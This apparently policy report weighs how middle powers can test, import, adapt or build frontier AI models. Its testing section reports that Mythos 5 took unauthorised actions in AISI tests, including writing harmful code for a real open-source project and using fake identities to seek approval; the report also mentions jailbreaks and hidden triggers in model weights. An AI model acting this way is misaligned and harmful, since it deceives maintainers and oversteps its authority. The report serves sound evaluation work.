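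Adapting a public model still gives attackers little that they could not get from the original. The new risk is mostly to the country that deploys it, especially if the model can take actions as well as produce text. Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous, and advises users to set explicit limits. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that any organisation can practise containing models on its own systems without owning a frontier model. That is probably the most useful advice for a country with a tiny safety budget. If an adapted model drafts translations for a clerk to check, testing it in the relevant languages before and after adaptation is probably enough. If a ministry gives the same model a login to the benefits system, the ministry needs to restrict the model's permissions tightly and keep someone on duty who can switch it off.

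## Who gets to test foreign frontier models?

A ministry that rents a foreign model relies on safeguards it did not build. It can check some of them by sending the model dangerous requests in Tamil or Portuguese and reading the replies. Testing whether the model could break into a power company's network if someone bypassed them requires access that developers have given to very few governments.

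### Four kinds of access

Any customer can test the finished product, which is enough to catch slanted answers, or refusals that work in English but fail in isiZulu. But this is a poor way to measure dangerous abilities. Fable 5, for example, hands requests about hacking to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but a customer running a hacking test would trigger it constantly and mostly measure Opus 4.8.

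Some testers get a model with its safeguards switched off, which lets them measure the most it can do. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, though the less restricted Mythos 5 excels at them. A government needs the results without safeguards to know what it would face if an attacker found a universal jailbreak.

Tests without safeguards are also the riskiest to run. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI, the British institute, had turned off the developers' cyber safeguards and allowed internet access in tests that led to nineteen unauthorised actions, seventeen of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent wrote harmful code for a real open-source project, then used fake identities to try to get the maintainer's approval. A human rejected the code.

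Testers may find the same flaws before or after a launch, but finding them earlier lets the developer fix them before the public uses the model. Government researchers who worked with Anthropic in 2025 received models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards, data about the classifiers and internal security information. Anthropic used their findings to improve its defences.

A tester who holds a model's weights needs nobody's permission to test it. They can run any test as often as their hardware allows, train away the model's refusals to see how it behaves without them, and study its internal activity. They still can't see the training data unless the developer publishes it.

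| Access | What a tester can find out | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | How the product answers and refuses, in any language | Any customer the supplier will serve |
| Safeguards switched off | The most the model can do | US and British institutes, plus vetted users of models such as Mythos |
| Before release | Flaws that the developer can still fix | The US institute, usually the British one, and private testers whom developers choose |
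| Weights | Abilities, the effect of retraining, and internal workings | Anyone with enough hardware, for open-weight models only |

### Who has tested American models

Before Fable 5's launch in June 2026, the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. In a separate public contest, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's launch announcement said that AISI had made progress towards one during a brief first round of testing. Three days later, while defending the model against the Commerce Department's order, Anthropic wrote only that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements are accurate, but the launch announcement is more informative for a foreign regulator.

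The US government tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Under 2024 agreements described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, CAISI receives major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to give it early access too. Tech Observer reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

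There is no public record of a government body in India, the UAE, Brazil, Indonesia or South Africa testing an American frontier model before release. CERT-In, India's cyber agency, has Mythos 5 but uses it to look for flaws in Indian systems. Companies don't publish every testing agreement, so a private arrangement could exist, but a government with one would have good reason to announce it.

None of the five belongs to the main international group of testers either. Governments set it up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore,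 South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya is the only African member. India has announced an institute but is not a member.

Outsiders can still use what the network publishes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises its first guidance, which covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable and get a model to perform at its best. A tester who does the last of these badly can easily conclude that a capable model is harmless. The French institute added advice for evaluators with little money. It suggests that they first identify the decision the test will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something.

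Membership doesn't give institutes access to models, however. Developers grant it voluntarily, and in September 2026 even the network's coordinator lost some of its access.

### Washington goes first

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 that month to selected American organisations without first giving it to AISI. In the company's simulations, severely harmful actions occurred in about 30 percent of runs, down from roughly 80 percent with Mythos 5, but AISI could not check that improvement before the launch. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's cyber office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An official said this was "because they're American companies" and described it as the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

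The request resembles a sequence that Trump had set out on 2 June in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order told agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Officials would help choose those partners.

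The order deals only with cyber ability, so it might not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but good at designing biological viruses. It also doesn't mention foreign governments. If officials treat AISI as one more trusted partner, it could wait a month while American testers work. Few developers would then want to delay a launch for a second government, especially after OpenAI moved GPT-5.6 from restricted preview to general release in 13 days.

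The framework might settle whether a developer may share a model abroad, but the White House has kept it secret. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials met their 1 August deadline but refused to disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. In September a coalition from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely not received the preview that bigger companies got. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments among the unanswered questions in *The Many Open Questions*, and described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system.

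The evidence so far suggests a rule about who tests models first, which officials can relax for friendly countries. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped its request and that developers could again give AISI early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, included no confirmation from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic. Even if the report is true, the reversal applies to Britain, which had a well-funded institute and a history of years of cooperation. India or Brazil would have no published rule to cite if it asked for the same treatment.

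### What open weights changed for Kimi K3

Nobody needs the US government's approval to test a Chinese open-weight model. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, CAISI (2026) and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability.

One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on the 41 browser flaws that K3 never fully exploited. It scores models on how far they get from a crash to full control. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then. The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert around 20 hours to finish. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models.

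K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models managed six and seven. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 percent. The network also had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate way in, so the result is weak evidence of how K3 would perform against a well-guarded bank.

The institutes could test K3 that early because Moonshot was already selling access to it. K3's weak safeguards were worrying for the public but made testing easier. Any customer with a skilled team could have run ExploitBench on K3 in the same week. Building an equivalent of The Last Ones would have taken longer, because experts have to design the simulated network. Other countries could not have reproduced the comparison with American models, because CAISI and AISI tested those models with safeguards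 disabled.

Publication of the weights changed what testers could do. In July the institutes had run only selected tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. UK AISI planned to wait for the weights before giving K3 the fuller set of tests it had used on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Moonshot did publish them, and TechInformed points out that third parties can now run K3 on their own machines. Three rented servers with eight Nvidia H100s each have enough memory to hold the compressed model and some working space. At $2 per chip-hour, a week would cost

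24 × 168 × $2 ≈ $8,000

or about half that with India's chip subsidy. An Indian or Brazilian university could therefore repeat the ExploitBench run many times and publish the results without asking anyone. It could also test K3 in Hindi or Portuguese, and measure how much local adaptation weakens its safeguards. The scarce resource is people who know how to get the best out of a model and keep it contained.

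Open weights give those testers no influence over the release. Four days before Moonshot planned to release K3's weights, two governments reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Moonshot released the weights anyway. A country that relies on testing open models will usually learn about a danger at the same time as the people who might exploit it.

### Can a government compel testing?

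Governments could also require access by law, but almost none do. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions about evaluating AI or verifying claims about it, in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Only six are in binding law, and only two of those, in the EU's AI Act and South Korea's 2025 framework law, apply to the company that built the model. In their summary, however, they credit only the EU with a binding duty on developers, so the Korean provision may be weaker than their detailed count implies.

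The EU requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them against deliberate attacks. Its AI Office can supervise models once they are on the market and impose fines. Eleven jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. AISI has no statutory mandate and relies on companies to submit their models voluntarily. Even the EU does not require developers to give independent testers access to their models.

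Elsewhere, 90 of the 136 provisions let companies assess their own models, and only 30 allow for an independent tester. The instruments usually name a type of test without a pass mark, so a developer could run the test, score badly and still comply. Tests of human uplift, which measure how much more a person can do with a model than without it, appear in only two documents, one from the EU and one from Britain. India's voluntary guidelines are among the few to mention testing whether operators can stop or override a system.

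So none of the five countries can compel OpenAI or Moonshot to submit a model for testing. Brazil's bill would impose some duties on developers, and Kenya, Chile and Nigeria have similar drafts.

It is debatable whether such a law would work. Anton Leicht, a sceptic discussed by Schwab and colleagues, thinks that even the EU's enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and that middle powers should focus on how people use models. The survey supports his scepticism about current law, since little of it is binding. But Indonesia blocked Grok and got xAI to agree to conditions, so a country with a large market can make demands of a company that wants to operate there. Testing a product already on sale seems a realistic demand, but testing before release is harder to insist on because the company can delay its launch in that country.

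Other countries may get some benefit from the EU's law. A company sells roughly the same trained model everywhere, so changes it makes after European tests could also reach users in Brazil. But the company can easily give European regulators full documentation and everyone else very little, so Brazil might get the safer model without the evidence that it is safer.

### What a country without access can do

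Testing in local languages requires only ordinary access, and the countries already have people who speak those languages. The network's joint test in ten languages used two open-weight models, so the participating institutes didn't need a developer's permission. A country outside the network could offer to add its own languages to the next round in return for a seat.

India has tried to get companies to share this work. At its February 2026 summit, the government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) describes them as voluntary pledges to broaden access and promote responsible deployment. One pledge is to strengthen evaluation across languages and local settings, but a company could keep it by running private tests that no Indian official sees. India should ask companies to publish their scores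 in each language on questions that Indian researchers wrote.

Most countries will have to rely on other people's reports to learn about models' dangerous abilities. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is free and covers two years of its tests. Even wealthy countries work this way. After Anthropic launched Fable 5, a Norwegian research centre published an assessment based on the company's documentation, without testing the models, as Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains. The centre compared the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. A small team in Pretoria could do the same, and would at least notice when a company stopped reporting a result.

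Readers of test reports cannot fill the gaps in them. Testers leave out sensitive details about hacking and biological weapons, with good reason, and they rarely cover Portuguese or Indonesian. Foreign readers also depend on the testers having access to the models. While Washington was keeping Mythos 5.1 from AISI, every government that relies on AISI's reports also went without its findings on that model.

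Procurement gives a government more direct power over a supplier. Under a 2026 Japanese guideline, departments buying generative AI use check sheets that require testing, with verification before release and again after any major model update. The guideline binds only companies that sell to the government, but their failures would matter most to it. The Australian state of New South Wales requires its agencies to assess whether they can shut a system down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception. Brazil's courts or India's railways could adopt either set of requirements almost unchanged.

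A buyer with a large contract could also ask for a test account with the safeguards off, for use by a named laboratory. *Securing Access to Frontier AI* (Chaudhuri, 2026) proposes an India–US "trusted corridor" for access to frontier models, and testing rights would fit naturally into it. Without such an agreement, an American supplier would probably obey the White House even if that broke its contract with a foreign ministry. The contract should therefore let the ministry stay on the version it has already tested until it can test the next one. This safeguard is practical as well as legal, because Anthropic's older models kept running in June when the newest became unavailable.

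The remaining option is voluntary promises from companies. The most recent are in the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), published on 9 November 2026. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the same text. Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

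The Paris Call's signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents and ways to shut systems down, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did any of the five countries.

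CeSIA is right that nobody can enforce the promise, because each company decides what is appropriate. The Call could still be useful to a government that wants to sign it and has a laboratory ready. That government could ask OpenAI or Anthropic to let the laboratory test the company's next model in the country's main languages, before release and without access to anything about weapons. Developers and Washington have few security reasons to object, and a company that refused would have to explain why the request was not appropriate.

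## How should a country decide?

A government with a good laboratory can learn a lot about a foreign model and still not know how far to rely on it. Few people who write about the choice think a middle power can match the United States or China alone. The Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip describes the decision as one between forms of controlled dependence. Most of the disagreement is about which form does the least damage when something goes wrong.

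### Importing the best models and keeping a spare

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, argues that middle powers should buy access to foreign frontier models because he thinks they have no realistic chance of building their own. He argues that even a slightly worse model can be a serious handicap. Companies that use one may lose to foreign rivals, tax offices and courts may struggle with a flood of AI-written filings, and security teams may face attackers with better tools. He wants governments to sign long-term framework agreements with developers, because developers can change the terms of an ordinary subscription whenever they like.

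The agreements should guard against three dangers. A supplier may raise its prices, so the customer has to be able to switch to another. A supplier that runs short of chips may favour customers at home, and the best protection is to buy from providers in several countries and own some chips. A supplier may also cut off access completely, which no contract can rule out. For that case, Leicht recommends secure domestic data centres for national-security work and a weaker model from a trusted ally, such as one from France's Mistral.

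Leicht has little faith in national champions. A government that has put a few hundred million dollars into its own laboratory will be tempted to wait another year for results, and may force its ministries to use the product in the meantime. Indian officials are already considering a rule that would keep foreign frontier models out of critical departments. Canada has instead committed up to $1.6 billion, presumably Canadian dollars, to buy shares in Cohere alongside private investors including Nvidia (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026). Leicht accepts limited support of this kind, provided departments remain free to buy something better.

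But an agreement with a developer does not bind the developer's government. In June, Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department within hours, whatever its contracts said. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS signals in a crisis, and Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance. Leicht admits that nobody can remove this risk entirely. His claim that a country can't stockpile AI capability is true of rented services, but a country can store the weights of an open model that is only a few months behind the best.

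*Against Comparative Advantage* argues for training a domestic model as a backup, on the grounds that a country can create an advantage it does not yet have. It cites South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea to favour machinery, where it saw a clearer advantage, over steel, and the American export bank then refused a loan for POSCO, a planned steel mill. By 1981 the World Bank was calling POSCO the most efficient steel producer in the world.

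POSCO is a single success picked with hindsight. A steel mill also stays useful for decades, whereas a model's price advantage can vanish within a year. The same essay has a stronger argument about security. Someone could hide a trigger in a model's weights that makes it misbehave on command, and researchers can't yet reliably find such triggers. An intelligence agency might therefore reasonably prefer a mediocre model trained at home to a better one from China, but the case for a tax office doing the same seems much weaker.

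### Building a frontier model together

In *The Moonshot*, written just after the June shutdown, Leicht (2026) estimates that it would cost a group of democracies roughly $500 billion over four years to build their own frontier model. He describes many of his figures as guesses that should be right to within an order of magnitude.

| Item | Cost, $ billion |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia chips and the data centres for them | 275–300 |
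| Payments to limit political opposition, such as help with energy bills | 80 |
| Staff, including about 150 senior researchers on $5–8 million a year | 65 |
| Buying teams and technology from existing companies such as Mistral | 25 |
| Renting computers until the data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents to write code in the first 18 months | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

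Leicht's estimate for the data centres, the largest item, looks high. They would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts, which would cost $190 billion to $227 billion at the $37.9 billion a gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates for the Abu Dhabi campus. Leicht adds a premium because the project would have little experience and would compete for scarce chips.

The European Union, Canada and Australia would form the core. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have an open invitation rather than a place in the core, because Leicht doubts that they would turn down a better offer from Washington. Other middle powers could pay for guaranteed access, with a lower status than members and without full votes. By doing so, India or Brazil would swap one foreign supplier for another, though probably a more predictable one.

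The best argument for the project is that every cheaper strategy depends on what others choose to do. Importing works only if the United States keeps selling, and relying on open models works only if somebody keeps publishing good ones. If both sources fail and frontier AI turns out to decide economic and military power, only a country with its own frontier model will be safe. Such rich countries could plausibly afford the project, which would cost about $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what five American companies may spend on capital projects in 2026.

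Chips are the project's weakest point, because Washington would have to allow the sale of three million of them to an effort designed to escape its control. Leicht proposes threatening to withhold things that American AI needs, above all the Dutch company ASML's machines for making advanced chips. He hopes Nvidia would then lobby for the project. But *Against Comparative Advantage* points out that such a threat works only if the country making it can endure American retaliation. European governments that depend on the United States for intelligence and defence would risk losing that support as well as the chips.

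Leicht himself does not expect the project to happen. In a podcast interview with Reed in June 2026, he said that probably no treasury in the world would happily pay its share and that each six months of delay would add about $100 billion.

He also rejects the cheaper compromise, a laboratory that stays a few months behind the leaders. He argues that if Washington blocks access to frontier models, the laboratory will have nothing to copy, and if it doesn't, importing is better. This leaves out the cases in between, which describe most of 2026. The June restrictions lasted weeks, and within five months an open-weight Chinese model was roughly level with Mythos 5 in a British test. That is only partial evidence against him, since the model's developer, Moonshot, has more resources than any laboratory in a middle power. Fable 5, built on the same model as Mythos 5, was also on public sale for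 most of that time, so competitors could study it.

### Bargaining and buying together

A country can also try to make itself hard to cut off. One approach, which Chatham House calls specialisation, is to concentrate on one or two parts of the supply chain that others can't easily replace, as the Netherlands did with ASML. Chatham House recommends that countries audit their existing strengths and have the power to block foreign takeovers. Specialisation gives a country leverage, but it takes a long time to build. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, for example, has been operating since 1987. Stanford FSI warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because its customers will then look for other suppliers.

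The second Chatham House path is alignment, meaning full commitment to one superpower in return for access and investment. The UAE, which had money and energy to offer, got chips and a campus this way much sooner than it could have alone. But junior partners have few options when the superpower's priorities change, and they may lose access to its rival's technology. The UAE's deal didn't protect local users of Fable 5 in June. A country that chooses alignment should therefore get its access rights in writing and keep enough engineers to be able to leave the partnership.

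Forethought, a research group, suggests that a country could tie AI developers to itself by hosting their data centres in return for guaranteed access, using so much AI that a cut-off would cost the developers dearly, or buying their shares. Hosting is the most promising option because a developer would lose computing power if relations broke down. Shares look like weak protection, since Qatar's stake in Anthropic made no difference in June.

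Stanford FSI also describes a "third stack", in which middle powers agree on common standards and pool their purchasing around open models and varied hardware. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) suggests that governments commit a fixed share of their purchases in advance, so that suppliers could borrow against the contracts. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. One percent of that would be €20 billion, twice the public money on offer in the EU's July 2026 tender for large AI computing centres. Airbus had launch customers and a company responsible for delivery, whereas Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative, had a standards association but no product, and never created a rival to the American clouds.

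Brookings would start with AI for power grids, ports, hospitals and similar systems, where buyers care who controls the software and may pay more for it. This seems more achievable than a shared chatbot. In general-purpose AI, countries that pooled their efforts around the best open models in 2026 would mostly be relying on Chinese ones.

Each member of such a group would also be tempted by a separate deal with Washington. Reuters reported in August on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. According to Brookings, the draft says that joining is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The letter is undated and may never have been sent. GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* cites a blunter objection from Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, who argued in July that middle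 powers have no coherent basis for alignment. The record of BRICS supports Colby, but Europe's jointly owned supercomputers show that countries that trust each other can cooperate.

### Which world are we in?

Much of this disagreement is about the future of the technology. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues (2026) reduce it to how fast the best models improve and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open or cheap alternatives. Combining these two variables gives four possible worlds.

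| | Large frontier premium | Small frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | **Chokepoint World.** Hold something Washington needs, so that it hesitates to cut off access. | **Transform or Die.** Strong models are available to everyone, so reorganise work quickly and strengthen defences. |
| Slow progress | **Tiered Access.** Suppliers rank their customers, but there is time to negotiate lasting agreements. | **Adopt for Advantage.** Use cheap models well and invest in local data and skills. |

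Carnegie's analysis puts Chokepoint World in the fast, large-premium corner and recommends supply-chain leverage there. The table places the other three names where they fit best, and the strategies beside them are inferred from the two variables. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. That advice is strongest in the right-hand column, where access is not the problem.

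AI progress in late 2026 is fast. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March report from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. At that time, no public model could finish a simulated attack on a company network. By July, the two strongest American models finished a similar attack in six or seven of ten attempts.

The advantage of frontier models over domestic ones depends on the task. In office work it is small, which is close to the situation described in Transform or Die. In cybersecurity it is larger, and in June a handful of American officials decided who could use the best tool. That put cyber agencies in the situation described in Chokepoint World. The same lag in months also matters more when progress is fast, because models improve more each month.

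The premium could grow, because Alibaba has kept its best model closed, American chip rules may slow Moonshot, and developers may learn to stop rivals from training on their models' answers. A planner should watch these developments more closely than any single model announcement.

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) uses different variables from Carnegie's, namely whether models become interchangeable and whether entering the market takes huge capital. In its "Brent Crude AI" scenario, both are true, and AI becomes like oil, a standard product that only giant companies can afford to produce. A small country could then switch suppliers easily but couldn't become one, a distinction that Carnegie's variables hide. The market for AI in office work in 2026 looks a lot like this, which favours buying models over training them at home even though the frontier premium is small.

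Carnegie's analysis finds that leverage in the supply chain helps in almost every future, but Indonesia and South Africa would need years to acquire it. Cheaper measures, such as keeping copies of good open models and having people who can run them, also help in at least three of the four worlds. In Chokepoint World, they only reduce the harm.

### Sovereignty as a planning problem

Singh and Sengupta try to express the choice mathematically. Their sovereignty score S, introduced earlier, combines control over data (D), computing (C) and models (M) with the fit to national languages and values (N). They add a budget and a measure of openness in the full model to study how a planner should set both.

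Spending on each pillar brings diminishing returns. For data,

D = 1 − e^(−a_D·x_D)

where x_D is the money spent on data and a_D is how much capacity each unit of money buys. C and N have the same form. When a_D·x_D equals 1, D is 0.63, and doubling the spending raises it only to 0.86. Control over models has an extra term:

M = 1 − e^(−a_M·x_M) + θ·D·C, up to a maximum of 1

θ measures how much data and computing help each other. The planner then maximises

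W = α·S + (1 − α)·g·ln(1 + k·O) − λ·p·O

subject to total spending staying within the budget B. The remaining symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W | Overall national benefit |
| O | Openness, from 0 (no foreign links) to 1 (fully connected) |
| α | Importance of sovereignty relative to openness, from 0 to 1 |
| g, k | Size of the benefits of openness, and how quickly they level off |
| p | Exposure that each extra unit of openness creates |
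| λ | How much the government minds that exposure |

Two rules follow. The planner should fund all the pillars that are worth funding until the last rupee adds the same amount to S in each. Openness should rise until its extra benefit equals its extra risk, which gives

O* = (1 − α)·g ÷ (λ·p) − 1 ÷ k

with the result held between 0 and 1.

The model's most useful idea is its spending rule, under which data and computing should grow together because idle chips and unused datasets add little. Singh and Sengupta suggest that India keep its public chips busy more than 75 percent of the time, with over 40 percent of the booked hours tied to Indian-language data, a target that anyone could check. The grants that the IT minister reported to Parliament in July would have kept those chips busy for about ten days.

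The openness rule is much less informative. Take α = 0.7, g = 1, k = 10 and λ·p = 0.5:

O* = 0.3 ÷ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5

If an episode like the June shutdown doubles λ·p from 0.5 to 1, optimal openness, O*, falls to 0.2. Complete isolation is the best policy when λ·p is 3, and complete openness is best when it is below about 0.27. Singh and Sengupta conclude that neither extreme is usually best, but their conclusion depends on numbers nobody has measured.

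They also compare the return on public spending with economists' estimates that raising a rupee of tax in India costs society 1.54 to 2.17 rupees. But they measure the return in points of sovereignty per rupee, so the comparison means nothing until somebody decides what a point is worth. Their model treats openness as separate from the pillars, but in practice most middle powers get C and M through foreign links. India buys its chips abroad, and Indonesia built its national model on American weights. S covers the whole country, so a minister can't use it to tell which service needs which model.

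### Three services and a fixed budget

That question is easier to answer with a smaller calculation. Suppose a government has $40 million a year for AI in a tax helpline, hospital triage and cyber defence. It scores each option as follows:

score = quality + ability to test − (chance of a cut-off × harm from a cut-off)

Quality and harm scores range from 0 to 10. For ability to test, a licensed model gets 1 point, an open-weight or adapted model gets 2 because the government holds its weights, and a home-trained model gets 3 because the government can also inspect its training data. The government assumes a 20 percent chance each year that a foreign supplier cuts off a licensed model long enough to cause harm. Models it runs itself carry no such risk. All numbers in the table are illustrative.

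| Use | Quality: licensed | Quality: open-weight | Quality: adapted | Quality: home-trained | Harm from a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax helpline | 9 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Hospital triage | 9 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Cyber defence | 9 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

For cyber defence, the licensed model scores 9 + 1 − 0.2 × 8 = 8.4. The same sum gives the other scores:

| Use | Licensed | Open-weight | Adapted | Home-trained |
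|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax helpline | 9.2 | 10 | **11** | 9 |
| Hospital triage | 8 | 9 | **10** | 8 |
| Cyber defence | **8.4** | 8 | 8 | 5 |

Licences cost $2 million a year each for the helpline and triage, and $6 million for cyber defence, where software agents use far more tokens. A small national computing facility costs $20 million a year, however many services share it. Adapting a model adds $3 million per service, and a home-trained model adds $40 million a year for training, experiments and staff. Home training would therefore cost at least $60 million a year including the facility, which is over budget, and the model would also be of lower quality. The best mix is adapted models for the helpline and triage and a licensed model for cyber defence, at 20 + 3 + 3 + 6 = $32 million.

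Ministries choosing separately would miss the savings from sharing the facility. Moving only the helpline onto it costs $21 million more than a licence and gains 1.8 points. Moving triage as well costs another $1 million and gains another 2 points. If the whole budget were only $15 million, the country could not afford the facility, and all three services would have to use licensed models, at $10 million a year.

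Changing the assumed chance of a cut-off never makes a licensed model the better choice for the helpline or triage. Even with no risk, it only ties for triage. The choice for cyber defence is much more sensitive to this assumption. The licensed model scores 10 − 8p, where p is the chance of a cut-off, and the open-weight model scores 8, so they are equal at p = 25 percent. A government that thinks the chance of another cut-off like June's is even slightly higher should choose the open-weight model. One extra point of quality in the open-weight model would also tip the choice to it, and Kimi K3.1 Pro may already provide that point.

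### Does the fallback work?

The cyber agency can use more than one model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, plus an open-weight model held at home, with regular tests of switching between them. If the agency keeps its licence and spends another $6 million a year on chips and drills for a local backup, its total bill is $38 million.

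A spare model helps much only if the switch succeeds and the weaker model can do the work. The table assumes that the switch works nine times in ten if staff have rehearsed it and three times in ten if they haven't. A good enough spare reduces the harm of a cut-off from 8 to 2, whereas one that is too weak reduces it only to 7. With a rehearsed switch to a good enough model, the expected harm is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6.

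| Arrangement for cyber defence | Expected harm from a cut-off | Score at a 20% risk | Risk above which the open model alone is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence only | 8 | 8.4 | 25% |
| Rehearsed, but spare too weak | 7.1 | 8.6 | 28% |
| Good spare, never rehearsed | 6.2 | 8.8 | 32% |
| Good spare, rehearsed | 2.6 | 9.5 | 77% |

If a government has a good backup model and has rehearsed switching to it, the licence is worth keeping at almost any plausible risk of losing access, so the government does not need an accurate forecast of American policy. The extra $6 million buys very little if the backup is weak or the switch is unrehearsed.

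Whether a domestic model is an adequate backup depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski think that sorting security logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to patch first don't need a frontier model. Finding unknown flaws before a well-equipped attacker does may need one. An agency should therefore list its tasks, test each one on both the foreign and domestic models, and decide in advance which tasks it will drop if it loses access to the foreign model.

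The backup model also has to be ready to run. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more linked accelerators, so an agency with the weights but no chips has no fallback. The agency also can't count on downloading the model in an emergency. Reports in July 2026 that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models prompted a protest letter on behalf of 179 technology founders and companies. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store lawfully obtained weights themselves.

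A useful drill would be to move real work onto the backup model for a day every few months. Staff would soon find instructions written for one model that confuse the other, or software that accepts only the usual supplier's format. They could also compare the two models' answers on the same cases. These drills are much easier when contracts require interchangeable formats, which Chatham House recommends for all government purchases of AI.

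The helpline and triage service also need a backup, because local computers fail too. Iranian strikes damaged data centres in the Gulf in March, and a fire or a bad update could disable a small national facility. A licensed foreign model is the sensible backup, since it costs almost nothing until someone uses it. The health ministry would need to decide in advance whether patients' records may go to a foreign company in an emergency, and nurses would need to practise working without any model.
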